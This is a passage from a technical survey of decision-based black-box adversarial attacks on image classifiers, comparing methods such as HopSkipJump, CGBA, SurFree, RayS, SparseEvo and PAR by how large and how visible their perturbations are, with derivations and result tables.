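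In an untargeted attack, this mostly replaces one white noise with another, so HopSkipJump leaves the same even spectrum as the Boundary Attack until the perturbation is small enough for the part needed for misclassification to matter. This noise is "high-frequency" only relative to photographs, which is how Yin and colleagues use the term.

In a targeted attack, grain gradually replaces the starting photograph. The region for the target label is often narrow, so the attacker probably has to halve more of the steps. The photograph should therefore stay visible for longer than the calculation implies.

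### QEBA's three subspaces

Li, Xu and colleagues, in *QEBA*, kept HopSkipJump's rounds but drew the probes from a subspace. They tried three kinds.

The spatial version draws a small grid of random numbers and enlarges it to full size by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between grid points with weighted averages. The rationale is that a classifier's gradient tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels. The frequency version uses the low-frequency coefficients of the DCT, as Guo and colleagues did. Both produce smooth noise, although interpolation does not cut off high frequencies sharply.

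The intrinsic version needs a reference network whose gradients the attacker can compute. The attacker collects gradients for many pictures and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. The probes are random mixtures of these directions. They are only as smooth as the reference network's gradients, so they are not necessarily low-frequency.

Li and colleagues also worked out when a smaller subspace helps. Let $m$ be the number of values in the picture, $n$ the dimension of the subspace and $\rho$ the length of the part of the unit normal that lies inside it. For very small probes at right angles to one another, the expected cosine is

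$$c_n\, \rho\, \sqrt{B/n},$$

where $c_n$ is between $2/\pi$ and 1, and is about 0.80 in high dimensions. A randomly chosen subspace has $\rho \approx \sqrt{n/m}$. The $n$ then cancels, and the cosine is no better than in the full space. Having fewer dimensions is therefore no use by itself. The subspace has to contain more than its proportional share of the normal.

QEBA reports reaching $\rho = 0.5$ with a sixteenth of the dimensions and puts the resulting cosine at around 0.06, which seems too high. Its formula gives about 0.04 for 100 probes and can't exceed 0.052, so the cosine is roughly twice its full-space value, not three times.

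A $\rho$ of 0.5 also means the subspace contains only a quarter of the normal's energy. Guo and colleagues' results implied about 40% for an even smaller subspace. The two groups attacked different networks and measured different things, but both shares are several times what a random subspace would contain.

### SurFree's search without an estimate

The perturbation doesn't shrink while the attacker is using queries to estimate the boundary's normal. Maho and colleagues plotted the perturbation's size against the number of queries and found long plateaus in HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA. Their attack, SurFree, tries many random directions instead of estimating the normal.

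For each random direction, the attacker works in the plane containing the original, the current picture and that direction. The candidates lie on a circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current picture. The attacker tests up to six points, initially at angles of 30, 20 and 10 degrees to either side. If one is misclassified, the attacker refines the angle by repeated halving. If none is, the attacker drops the direction and narrows the angles.

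Lines drawn from the two ends of the circle's diameter to any other point on the circle meet at a right angle. If the boundary is a straight line within the plane, the circle therefore crosses it at the foot of the perpendicular from the original, which is the closest boundary point in that plane.

SurFree adapts its directions to the original picture instead of using white noise. The attacker sets each selected low-frequency coefficient to −1, 0 or +1, then multiplies it by an amount that grows with the picture's corresponding coefficient. The noise is therefore strongest in patterns the picture already contains, where Maho and colleagues expect masking to hide it.

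### CGBA's semicircle

In *CGBA*, Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) combined the two ideas. The attacker estimates the normal with probes, starting with 30 in the first round, and then searches along a semicircle in the plane that contains the current perturbation and the estimate. If $\hat{v}$ is the current perturbation's direction and $\hat{\zeta}$ a new direction in the plane, the point to test is

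$$x + R\,(\hat{\zeta} \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{\zeta},$$

where $x$ is the original. Every such point is at least as close to the original as the current picture.

GeoDA searches in a straight line from the original image along the estimated normal until the label changes. This works well if the boundary is flat and the estimate is accurate. Otherwise, the line may meet the boundary far away or miss it. Reza and colleagues give an example with a parabolic boundary whose nearest point to the original is at distance $h$. When the current point is $2.83h$ away, the straight search finds another point at $2.83h$ and makes no progress, while the semicircular search finds one at $1.12h$.

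The flat-boundary model shows how much each round gains. If the boundary is at distance $D$, the current perturbation has a cosine of $D/R$ with the normal. The estimate has a cosine of $c$ and is nearly at right angles to the perturbation. The best direction in their plane has a squared cosine equal to the sum of the two squares, so the new distance $R'$ satisfies

$$\left(\frac{D}{R'}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{D}{R}\right)^2 + c^2.$$

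Averaging $B$ probes gives $c^2 \approx 0.64B/n$, a gain of $0.64/n$ per query. One random direction, as in SurFree, gives $1/n$ on average but takes several queries to test and refine. In this model, then, averaging probes gains more per query, contrary to what Maho and colleagues expected.

Real attacks don't follow the model closely. It predicts that five times as many queries will reduce the distance by a factor of about 2.2, but CGBA's median distance fell by a factor of 4.2 between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. The boundary is probably not flat at those distances. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2026) builds on CGBA to estimate the boundary's curvature from labels alone, which could help test the assumption that it is flat.

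Sharply curved boundaries are more common in targeted attacks, and on these boundaries a search along the semicircle can end at a poor point. A variant called CGBA-H therefore uses the semicircle only to find a misclassified picture, then searches the straight line from that picture to the original for the boundary.

### How small the perturbations get

The table gives median L2 norms on ResNet-50, with grey levels in brackets. Chen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet images. Reza and colleagues used 1,000 images for untargeted attacks and 1,000 pairs for targeted ones, and started every attack from the same point.

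| Attack | Tested by | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | Chen and colleagues | 9.75 (6.4) | 2.30 (1.5) | 0.84 (0.6) |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | Reza and colleagues | 13.42 (8.8) | 3.76 (2.5) | 1.79 (1.2) |
| GeoDA, untargeted | Reza and colleagues | 8.41 (5.5) | 3.54 (2.3) | 2.20 (1.4) |
| SurFree, untargeted | Reza and colleagues | 8.44 (5.5) | 2.65 (1.7) | 0.97 (0.6) |
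| CGBA, untargeted | Reza and colleagues | 6.03 (4.0) | 1.44 (0.9) | 0.59 (0.4) |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | Chen and colleagues | 71.99 (47) | 38.79 (25) | 10.95 (7.2) |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | Reza and colleagues | 64.27 (42) | 34.58 (23) | 7.99 (5.3) |
| CGBA-H, targeted | Reza and colleagues | 56.01 (37) | 21.83 (14) | 4.03 (2.6) |

In Chen and colleagues' test, the Boundary Attack's median untargeted perturbation was still 36.9 after 1,000 queries, nearly four times HopSkipJump's. Both attacks leave noise with the same white spectrum, so HopSkipJump's is less visible only because it is weaker.

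Reza and colleagues compared HopSkipJump, which probed all 150,528 dimensions, with GeoDA, SurFree and CGBA, which searched coarse subspaces. They also ran CGBA on 100 images with different ratios $r$ to see how much the subspace matters.

| Ratio $r$ | 1,000 queries | 2,500 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 10.49 | 4.09 | 2.07 | 1.19 |
| 1/2 | 7.02 | 3.06 | 1.59 | 0.96 |
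| 1/4 | 5.29 | 2.42 | 1.49 | 0.88 |
| 1/8 | 4.72 | 2.35 | 1.43 | 1.05 |
| 1/12 | 4.81 | 2.39 | 1.65 | 1.41 |

After 1,000 queries, CGBA's perturbation is half as large when its probes keep 1/4 of the waves along each axis as when they keep 3/4. At 3/4, it isn't much smaller than HopSkipJump's 13.42, so most of CGBA's early advantage seems to come from coarse probes. By 10,000 queries the ratio matters less, and CGBA's perturbation is smaller than HopSkipJump's 2.49 at every setting, which suggests that the semicircular search then matters more.

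Attacks restricted to the smallest subspaces improve quickly at first but end with worse results. Maho and colleagues predicted this trade-off, but Guo and colleagues saw nearly the opposite with the Boundary Attack.

### Is CGBA's visible noise high-frequency?

For ImageNet, Reza and colleagues set the ratio to 1/4 "in frequency subspace", so every probe and every estimated normal is a mixture of the coarsest 56 × 56 waves per channel. The finest of these waves completes 28 cycles across the picture, with bands 4 pixels wide. The attacker adds nothing finer after the start, apart from small errors where a value reaches the limit of its range.

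For untargeted attacks, Reza and colleagues describe CGBA's starting direction only as random or as "arbitrary random noise", and never say that it is coarse. *GSBA$^K$*, a later attack paper by some of the same researchers, also describes CGBA as starting from a random direction. If that means independent noise in every pixel, 15/16 of its energy lies outside the coarse subspace.

The semicircle determines how much of the starting direction remains. If the old perturbation has length $R$, a new one at an angle $\psi$ to it has length $R' = R\cos\psi$. When the estimated direction is at right angles to the old perturbation, the old direction supplies a fraction $\cos\psi = R'/R$ of the new perturbation's length. The product of these fractions over all rounds is $R_k/R_0$, the fraction supplied by the starting direction, where $R_0$ is the length of the first perturbation and $R_k$ that of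 the latest. This doesn't require a flat boundary. If the estimates lean towards the current perturbation, as they should late in the attack, even less of the starting direction remains.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that Gaussian noise reached ResNet-50's boundary at an average L2 norm of 49.4. If CGBA starts at about that distance, then when its perturbation has an L2 norm of 6.03, the starting noise supplies 12% of that norm and 1.5% of the energy, or about 0.5 of the 4 grey levels. By 2,500 queries, when the median norm is 2.55, it supplies less than 0.1 grey levels.

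So the visible part of an untargeted CGBA perturbation on ImageNet is not really high-frequency, whichever kind of random start the attacker uses. Any artefacts should look like soft coloured blotches at least 4 pixels wide. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median noise of 8.8 grey levels has a component of about 8.5 levels outside the coarse subspace and one of about 2.2 inside it. CGBA has almost no fine grain, at about 0.5 levels, but its coarse component is stronger than HopSkipJump's, at about 3.9.

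This answer depends on the default settings. On CIFAR-10, Reza and colleagues searched the full space, so the noise is white, though it measured only about 2 grey levels after 1,000 untargeted queries. A targeted attack on ImageNet starts at a distance of around 85, and plain CGBA's median distance was still 79 after 1,000 queries. By the same rule, the starting photograph supplied about 93% of the perturbation's length, so a viewer would mostly see a ghost image of that photograph.

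A better starting point reduces this problem. Reza and colleagues tried 50 photographs of the target class instead of one, which cut the initial distance by more than 30 for about 110 extra queries. *GSBA$^K$* also avoids the random start, but it needs the classifier's scores to estimate a gradient with low-frequency noise at the original picture, which it then follows to the boundary.

### Low-rank perturbations

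In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that perturbations have a simple structure which attackers can learn in advance. Near the original, they treat the network's scores as linear functions of the pixel values. Let $m$ now be the gap between the correct label's score and the runner-up's, and $w$ the gradient that says how to close it. The shortest perturbation that does so is

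$$\delta^* = \frac{m}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

Since $w$ is the difference between two labels' gradients, $\delta^*$ lies in the span of the labels' gradients. With 1,000 labels, that span has at most 1,000 dimensions out of 150,528.

The proof covers only the necessary part of a perturbation. The leftover noise in an unfinished decision-based attack can lie in any direction the attacker samples. The subspace also differs from image to image, so the proof doesn't show that one small subspace works for all images.

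Liu and colleagues measured a somewhat different property, how much attacks change a picture's singular values. A singular value decomposition writes a table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns, each a column multiplied by a row, and the singular values are the patterns' strengths. A table has low rank if a few patterns suffice. For 1,000 pictures attacked with PGD or Carlini–Wagner, about 70% of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. These results don't directly confirm the proof, because a perturbation from a small space of pictures can still have full rank as a table of pixels. They also don't show what noise HopSkipJump leaves, because both attacks use gradients.

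A low-rank perturbation can still be high-frequency. A fine checkerboard has rank 1, because it is the product of one alternating column and one alternating row, but it contains the finest detail an image can hold. Perturbations from the low-frequency corner of the DCT do have low rank. One made from the coarsest 56 × 56 waves has a rank of at most 56 in each channel, out of a possible 224, while white noise almost always has full rank.

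Liu and colleagues apply the idea without access to the target's gradients. They compute gradients on a reference network using separate pictures, keep the most important components and train an autoencoder on them. The attacker then generates probes from the autoencoder's compressed code. This resembles QEBA's intrinsic subspace, with a learned network in place of principal components. They report that the method made score-based and decision-based attacks more efficient, even when the reference network and pictures differed substantially from the target's. The frequencies in the resulting noise depend on what the autoencoder has learned to produce, and the low-rank argument gives no reason to expect smooth patterns.

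## Changing few pixels, or every pixel by the same amount: sparse and ray-search attacks

The Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and CGBA are all designed to reduce the L2 norm of the noise, and they change nearly every pixel by a different amount. Minimising another norm produces noise that looks quite different, even against the same classifier.

The linear model that Liu and colleagues used shows why. To close a score gap $m$ when the gradient is $w$, the perturbation has to satisfy $\sum_i w_i\delta_i \ge m$. An attacker minimising the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any value, moves every value by the same amount, $m/\sum_i|w_i|$, up where $w_i$ is positive and down where it is negative. This spreads small changes over the whole picture. Minimising the L0 norm, the number of values changed, means picking the values with the largest effects and moving each as far as its range allows,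 which produces a few strong specks. An attacker who sees only labels doesn't know the $w_i$ and has to search for either pattern.

### Sparse attacks: restoring pixels while the label stays wrong

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Pointwise attack to test classifiers of handwritten digits. The attacker adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the label is wrong. The attacker then resets the changed pixels one at a time, keeping each reset if the label is still wrong. The attack ends when resetting any one of the remaining changed pixels would bring back the correct label.

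A different set of pixels might still be smaller, but finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The attack is also slow on large pictures because each reset takes a query, and a 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, compared with 784 in an MNIST digit.

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022), in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, replaced this one-by-one search with an evolutionary algorithm, SparseEvo. An untargeted attack again starts from salt-and-pepper noise, and a targeted one from a photograph of the target class. Each candidate is a list of bits, one per pixel. A 1 means that the pixel takes its colour from the starting picture, and a 0 means that it keeps its original colour, so the attacker never has to search for colours. The attacker keeps a population of candidates that fool the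 classifier and repeats four steps:

1. Pick two candidates at random and mix them, taking each bit from one or the other with equal probability.
2. Copy the best candidate and switch off every 1 that is a 0 in the mixture.
3. Switch off a random fraction of the remaining 1s.
4. Query the resulting picture. If the label is wrong and the picture is closer to the original than the worst candidate, replace that candidate.

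Vo and colleagues aim to change few pixels, but they measure closeness with the L2 norm because it worked better than the sum of absolute changes. In one example, changing 78 pixels makes a classifier label a traffic light as a street sign. They also tried to make dense attacks such as HopSkipJump sparse by keeping only a limited number of the changed pixels, but found this ineffective. That makes sense if most of a dense perturbation is leftover noise, because no small group of pixels would then be enough to cause the misclassification.

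*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) restores values in groups, each containing 0.1 to 0.4% of the values that still differ from the original. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns from the results of its earlier choices, picks the group size and the order of testing. The paper compares the three attacks on ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet pictures for each type of attack. The table gives the median share of colour values still changed, with the equivalent number of whole pixels in a 224 × 224 picture in brackets.

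| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 5,000 queries | Targeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.24% (120) | 0.16% (80) | 75% (37,000) | 66% (33,000) |
| SparseEvo | 0.26% (130) | 0.23% (115) | 2.8% (1,400) | 0.70% (350) |
| RLGPA | 0.04% (20) | 0.04% (20) | 1.2% (580) | 0.34% (170) |

RLGPA can restore one colour channel of a pixel and leave the others changed, so its 20 pixels' worth of changes could affect as many as 60 pixels.

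The untargeted results partly conflict with those of Vo and colleagues, who found SparseEvo better than Pointwise at every budget. Here Pointwise has the lower median, although SparseEvo got more of the images below 1%. RLGPA isn't always ahead: in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it was still changing 8.7% of the values after 1,000 queries, compared with 2.1% for SparseEvo.

Reinforcement learning may also matter less to RLGPA than the attack's name suggests. On CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same result with a fixed rule that first tests the groups whose values have been easiest to restore so far. The attack changed a median of 25.5 values with this rule and 24.5 with the learned schedule. The median was 128 when the values were not regrouped during the attack.

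If the attacker stops a targeted attack early, the picture still contains pieces of the target photograph. After 20,000 queries of Pointwise, about two thirds of the values come from that photograph. After 10,000 queries of SparseEvo, about 1,400 specks in the photograph's colours remain. Saving the picture doesn't weaken these attacks if the starting picture has whole grey levels, because every pixel then comes from one of two whole-number pictures.

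*SegPAR* (2026) extends label-only sparse attacks to semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel instead of the picture as a whole.

### GreedyPixel needs scores as well as labels

GreedyPixel changes one pixel at a time, so it is "pixel-wise" in the narrow sense, but it isn't a decision-based attack. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, first rank the pixels by the gradient of a substitute network. For each pixel in turn, the attacker tries the eight ways of moving its three colour values up or down by a fixed amount, and keeps the one that most reduces

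$$\ell(x') = Z(x')_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z(x')_i.$$

$Z$ holds the target's logits, the raw scores that determine its label, so $\ell$ is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. An attacker who saw only labels could rarely choose among the eight options, because a small change to one pixel almost never changes the label.

The method also takes many queries on large pictures. One pass over every pixel takes 8,192 on a 32 × 32 picture and 401,408 on a 224 × 224 one.

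GreedyPixel tries only the two extreme values because strong attacks mostly use them. In 1,000 images attacked with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, about 70% of the changes were exactly at the permitted limit.

### Ray search: one amount, many signs

Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, apply the same idea to an attack that sees only labels. They consider only perturbations that change every value by the same amount, $r$, up or down. A direction $d$ is then a list of $n$ plus and minus signs, and the attacker looks for the one that needs the smallest amount:

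$$\min_{d \in \{-1,+1\}^n} g(d), \qquad g(d) = \min\{r > 0 : C(x + rd) \neq y\}.$$

The attacker starts with a plus sign for every pixel, which brightens the whole picture evenly. The attacker then flips the signs one block at a time, starting with the whole list, then halves, quarters, eighths and so on. After each flip, the attacker queries the model with the picture changed by the smallest successful amount found so far. If the model returns the correct label, the attacker undoes the flip, and this takes one query. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the flip and finds the new, smaller amount by repeated halving.

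Chen and Gu counted an attack as successful once the change per pixel fell to 0.05, or 12.75 grey levels. With up to 10,000 queries per picture, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 ImageNet pictures against ResNet-50, compared with 19.9% for HopSkipJump. RayS used a median of 296 queries.

That gap doesn't mean RayS leaves fainter noise. A change of 12.75 grey levels everywhere has an L2 norm of 19.4, about three times CGBA's median after 1,000 queries. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 grey levels, the size of CGBA's median perturbation, would fail the same test because about ten of its 150,528 values would change by more than 16.

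*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the repeated halving. The attacker flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both versions with the same amount of change. If only one version fools the classifier, its boundary is nearer, and the attacker keeps that version without measuring either distance exactly. If both fool the classifier, the attacker tries a smaller amount. If neither does, the attacker gives up on the pair if this was the first test, and otherwise tries a larger amount.

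The best amount to test is the median boundary distance, assuming that the two distances are independent and that each is below the tested amount with the same probability $a$. The test then separates them with probability $2a(1-a)$, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at $a = 1/2$. At the median, the attacker therefore needs two tests on average, or four queries. The version that uses this rule averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per pair, compared with about 10 for one of RayS's boundary searches.

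Two attacks from 2026 improve the starting signs. DPAttack, from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, takes them from the starting noise described earlier, which matches the picture's own variation at each frequency. On ResNet-50 this start reached the boundary at an average of 20 grey levels, compared with 132 for RayS's even brightening. DPAttack then flips groups made from runs of equal signs, so that the search doesn't cut through the starting pattern. The paper gives these success rates on ResNet-50 at a limit of 12.75 grey levels:

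| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 16.5% | 25% | 70.5% | 89.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| DPAttack | 55% | 66% | 92% | 97.5% |

The faster attacks, ADBA and DPAttack, don't necessarily leave fainter noise. They stop as soon as they get within the limit, so a typical successful attack may still change every value by nearly 12.75 grey levels.

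*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts ray search to targeted attacks, where the main difficulty is finding any list of signs that leads to the target label. It uses a plus wherever a photograph of the target class is brighter than the original and a minus wherever it is darker. On ImageNet, 10.1% of these sign lists reached the target label at some amount of change, compared with 0.5% when the photograph came from another class. The starting noise should contain the outlines of the target photograph, because the signs change wherever one picture goes from brighter to darker than the other.

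### The spectra of specks and blocks

A single changed pixel contains every frequency. If pixel $n$ in a row of $N$ changes by $a$, the DCT formula gives

$$g_k = a\,\lambda_k \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}.$$

The squared coefficients add up to $a^2$. They vary from one wave to the next, but no range of frequencies dominates. Dense independent noise also has a flat spectrum, so a power spectrum can't distinguish isolated specks from even grain. In a speck, the waves all reinforce one another at one point and cancel elsewhere, while in grain they combine at random. Specks that form clumps, such as leftover pieces of a target photograph, contain more coarse detail.

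A block of equal changes is mostly low-frequency. For a block $b$ pixels wide, the power at $f$ cycles per pixel is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\sin \pi f b}{\sin \pi f}\right)^2.$$

This first falls to zero at $f = 1/b$, and about 90% of the energy is below that frequency, which is 28 cycles per image for a block 8 pixels wide in a 224-pixel row. The other 10% comes from the block's sharp edges and extends to the highest frequencies. By contrast, the noise that Guo and colleagues drew from the low-frequency corner of the DCT has a hard cut-off.

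RayS and ADBA treat the picture as one long list of values, so their blocks are stretches of that list, not squares. PyTorch, the software used in both papers, normally stores all the red values row by row, then all the green ones, then all the blue ones. A block is therefore a horizontal band in one colour, until it becomes shorter than a row. Each flip takes at least one query, so after 296 queries RayS can't have reached blocks smaller than 588 values, or 2.6 rows. A typical successful perturbation should look like coloured horizontal stripes instead of grain, with almost no fine detail along the rows but possibly plenty from one row to the next.

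These stripes come from the order of the search, not from what the classifier responds to. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* found that the signs of the strongest 2% of the classifier's gradient values stayed the same for only about one pixel in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. Ray search would need blocks of one or two values to match these signs, and testing all those blocks would take tens of thousands of queries.

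An attack doesn't need to match every sign, though. The same paper cites evidence that matching the signs of the strongest 20 to 30% of gradient values is enough to fool classifiers more than 70% of the time. The other gradient values contribute less, but ray search still changes the corresponding pixel values by the full amount. Unlike an L2 attack, it can't shrink this leftover noise separately.

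### Fifty specks or faint grain

Changing 50 pixels by 0.5 in all three channels gives an L2 norm of $\sqrt{50 \times 3 \times 0.25} \approx 6.1$. Changing every value in the image by 4 grey levels, with random signs, gives the same norm.

| Measure | 50 changed pixels | 4 grey levels everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Largest change | 127.5 grey levels | 4 grey levels |
| Pixels changed | 50 | 50,176 |
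| SSIM on a blank grey picture | about 0.96 | about 0.78 |

The first picture has isolated specks and the second has faint grain. SSIM scores the first higher because it averages over windows across the whole picture, and most of those windows contain no speck.

The specks may well be easier to see than the grain, because texture hides the grain much better. Even in foliage with a standard deviation of 40 grey levels, a speck differs from the original pixel by more than three standard deviations. Viewing the image from further away also hides the grain more, since neighbouring positive and negative changes cancel. Averaging over 3 × 3 pixels, which roughly imitates this effect, reduces the grain to about 1.3 grey levels but leaves a spot of 14 grey levels where each speck was.

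There is little direct evidence on which of the two kinds of change viewers notice more. Zhang and colleagues' example of an easily seen patch suggests that concentrated changes stand out, but a patch is larger than a single pixel, and the example wasn't a test with viewers. The GreedyPixel paper argues the opposite, that changing few pixels can give high visual quality while flipping whole blocks often leaves visible artefacts. It gives this as a reason for the attack's design, not as a finding from viewers.

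The answer may also depend on how closely people look. Fifty specks change only 0.1% of the pixels, so someone glancing at a busy photograph could miss them all. In a close comparison with the original, though, people would probably find the specks before noticing the grain.

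## Distributing noise unevenly: what the classifier tolerates and what the eye tolerates

Between the extremes of isolated specks and even grain, an attacker can make the noise strong in some parts of a picture and faint in others. The classifier may respond little to noise in some regions, so the attacker can remove it there and reduce the total noise while keeping the image misclassified. The attacker can also leave noise in regions where the eye may overlook it, which makes noise of a given size harder to see. These two approaches don't always favour the same pixels.

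### Adding noise where there is already noise

The Boundary Attack draws noise of the same strength for every colour value. Shi, Han and Tian, in *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling*, replace this draw with an uneven one and call the result Customized Adversarial Boundary, or CAB. If $z$ is the current perturbation, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw a random number for each value $i$, with a standard deviation equal to $|z_i|$, the size of the current change there.
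2. If earlier draws from the same picture brought back the correct label, subtract their average from the new draw, which steers it away from directions that failed.
3. Combine the draw with a short inward move, but apply both only to the 20% of values where the current perturbation is largest.
4. Query the result. After a success, clear the list of failures and shorten both moves by 1%.

The first step does the same job as the difference mask in *Guessing Smart*.

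Shi and colleagues treat the size of the current noise at each value as a guide to how sensitive the classifier is to that value. This makes sense if the attack starts from an image made with a substitute network's gradients, since the larger changes then tend to be where the substitute is sensitive. If the attack starts from random noise, the initial sizes are random and carry no information about the classifier.

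Most of their tests used the first kind of start. With ResNet-101 as the substitute, the median L2 norms on ImageNet after 300 queries were as follows, with grey levels in brackets.

| Target network | Start | Boundary Attack | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 3.06 (2.0) | 2.98 (2.0) | 2.39 (1.6) |
| VGG-19 | 3.23 (2.1) | 2.90 (1.9) | 1.95 (1.3) |
| SENet-154 | 4.37 (2.9) | 4.09 (2.7) | 3.12 (2.0) |

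CAB's perturbations are 20 to 33% smaller than the Boundary Attack's, but all of them are faint. From random starts on CIFAR-10, where the noise is much stronger, the median after 300 queries was 31 grey levels with the Boundary Attack and 25 with CAB. This 19% reduction is similar to the gain from substitute-made starts, so CAB's advantage can't depend entirely on noise that already reflects the classifier's sensitivity. On Tiny-ImageNet, the uneven draw alone reduced the median norm from 0.496 to 0.314, and the other two changes together brought it to 0.269.

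Uneven noise can still be white. If the draws are independent but value $n$ has its own variance $s_n^2$, the earlier derivation gives an expected power in wave $k$ of $\sum_n W_{kn}^2 s_n^2$. This is an average of the variances, weighted slightly differently for each wave. Unless the variances follow a regular fine pattern, the average is nearly the same for all but the coarsest waves. CAB therefore changes where the grain is but hardly changes its frequency.

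### Clearing the noise patch by patch

Shi, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, measure the classifier's tolerance more directly. They take a misclassified noisy picture, multiply the noise in one patch by a factor $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, and look for the smallest $\kappa$ that keeps the label wrong. A value of 0 means the patch needs no noise, and a value of 1 means any reduction brings back the correct label. On a small vision transformer, they could remove all the noise from many of the 196 patches, one at a time, and the picture stayed misclassified.

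The Boundary Attack shrinks the noise everywhere at once, so the most sensitive patches determine whether a step fails, and the attacker keeps carrying useless noise in the others. Measuring every patch's $\kappa$ would take too many queries. Patch-wise Adversarial Removal (PAR) therefore tests only whether a patch can be cleared:

1. Divide the picture into patches of 56 × 56 pixels, which gives 16 patches for a 224 × 224 picture.
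2. Pick the untested patch with the most noise, restore its original pixels and query the result.
3. If the label is still wrong, keep the patch clean. Otherwise put the noise back and don't test that patch again at this size.
4. When no noisy patches are left to test, halve the patch width and start again. Stop after the 7 × 7 patches.

This took an average of 203 queries on VGG-19 and 247 on ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer. Going down to single pixels took more than 800 queries, which left fewer for the Boundary Attack that followed, so the final perturbation was slightly larger.

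PAR can run alone or prepare a starting picture for another attack. The table gives median L2 norms on ImageNet. The budget seems to have been 1,000 queries, since Shi and colleagues state that number for their example pictures. The starting noise had a median norm of 58.6 on ResNet-101 and 96.3 on ViT-S/16.

| Attack | ResNet-101, alone | ResNet-101, after PAR | ViT-S/16, alone | ViT-S/16, after PAR |
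|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | 9.19 | – | 15.10 | – |
| HopSkipJump | 35.13 | 8.92 | 65.81 | 14.55 |
| Boundary Attack | 16.25 | 7.29 | 21.52 | 11.09 |
| SurFree | 12.27 | 6.08 | 15.88 | 9.79 |
| CAB | 11.20 | 4.73 | 18.69 | 6.19 |

PAR helped every attack. It reduced the starting norm by a factor of 6.4 on both networks, so it works about as well on an ordinary convolutional network as on a vision transformer, although the paper presents it as an attack on vision transformers. In targeted attacks on a network that combines the two designs, PAR alone reached a median of 39.8 (26 grey levels), compared with 52.6 for the Boundary Attack.

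HopSkipJump does far worse here than in the tests by Chen and colleagues and by Reza and colleagues, where its median after 1,000 queries was 10 to 13. This is probably because Shi and colleagues round each picture to whole grey levels before querying the classifier, which erases most of HopSkipJump's tiny probes. Without PAR, CAB had a better median on ResNet-101 than the Boundary Attack but a worse average (19.5 against 18.2), so it must have left large perturbations on some pictures.

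The L2 norm makes PAR's noise look fainter than it is. PAR removes noise from some patches and leaves it at full strength in the rest. On ResNet-101, the starting noise is about 39 grey levels across the whole image. If the norm falls from 58.6 to 9.19 only because patches become clean, about $(9.19/58.6)^2$, or 2.5%, of the image is still noisy. That area equals 25 patches of 7 × 7 pixels, each with noise of 39 grey levels and sharp edges against a clean background. Noise with the same norm spread evenly over the image would be 6 grey levels.

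A viewer would probably notice the square patches much more easily than the even grain, unless the patches fall on busy texture. The appearance also depends on which attack follows PAR. The Boundary Attack draws noise for the whole picture, so it puts some grain back into the clean areas. CAB adds no noise to values that already match the original, so the noise stays in the same patches. At CAB's final norm of 4.73, the noise in those patches would still be about 20 grey levels.

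### How much change the eye tolerates

A just-noticeable difference (JND) model estimates, for each pixel, the smallest change that a viewer can detect. Engineers developed such models for image and video compression, where the encoder can save space by storing hard-to-see detail less accurately. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, use one to limit an attack. Their threshold for a pixel combines two effects:

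$$\text{JND} = T + L - 0.3\,\min(T, L).$$

$T$ is texture masking and $L$ is luminance adaptation, which is how the threshold varies with background brightness. The last term accounts for overlap between the two effects. If $T = 10$ and $L = 3$, the threshold is 12.1 grey levels instead of 13.

To find $T$, the attacker applies four 5 × 5 filters to a greyscale version of the picture. Each filter responds to brightness changes in one direction. The attacker takes the strongest response at each pixel and multiplies it by a slightly blurred map of the picture's edges, so $T$ is large along strong edges and zero in a clear sky.

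$L$ depends on the average brightness $b$ around the pixel. The classic formula is

$$L = \begin{cases} 17\left(1 - \sqrt{b/127}\right) + 3 & \text{if } b \le 127 \\ \frac{3}{128}(b - 127) + 3 & \text{if } b > 127. \end{cases}$$

| Background brightness | 0 (black) | 32 | 64 | 127 (mid-grey) | 191 | 255 (white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in grey levels | 20 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

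Wang and colleagues print the first line without the final 3. Their version gives 17 on black, falls to 0 at mid-grey and then jumps to 3 just above it. This is probably a misprint, because a threshold of zero would mean people can see any change on mid-grey, however small. With the 3 restored, the two lines also meet.

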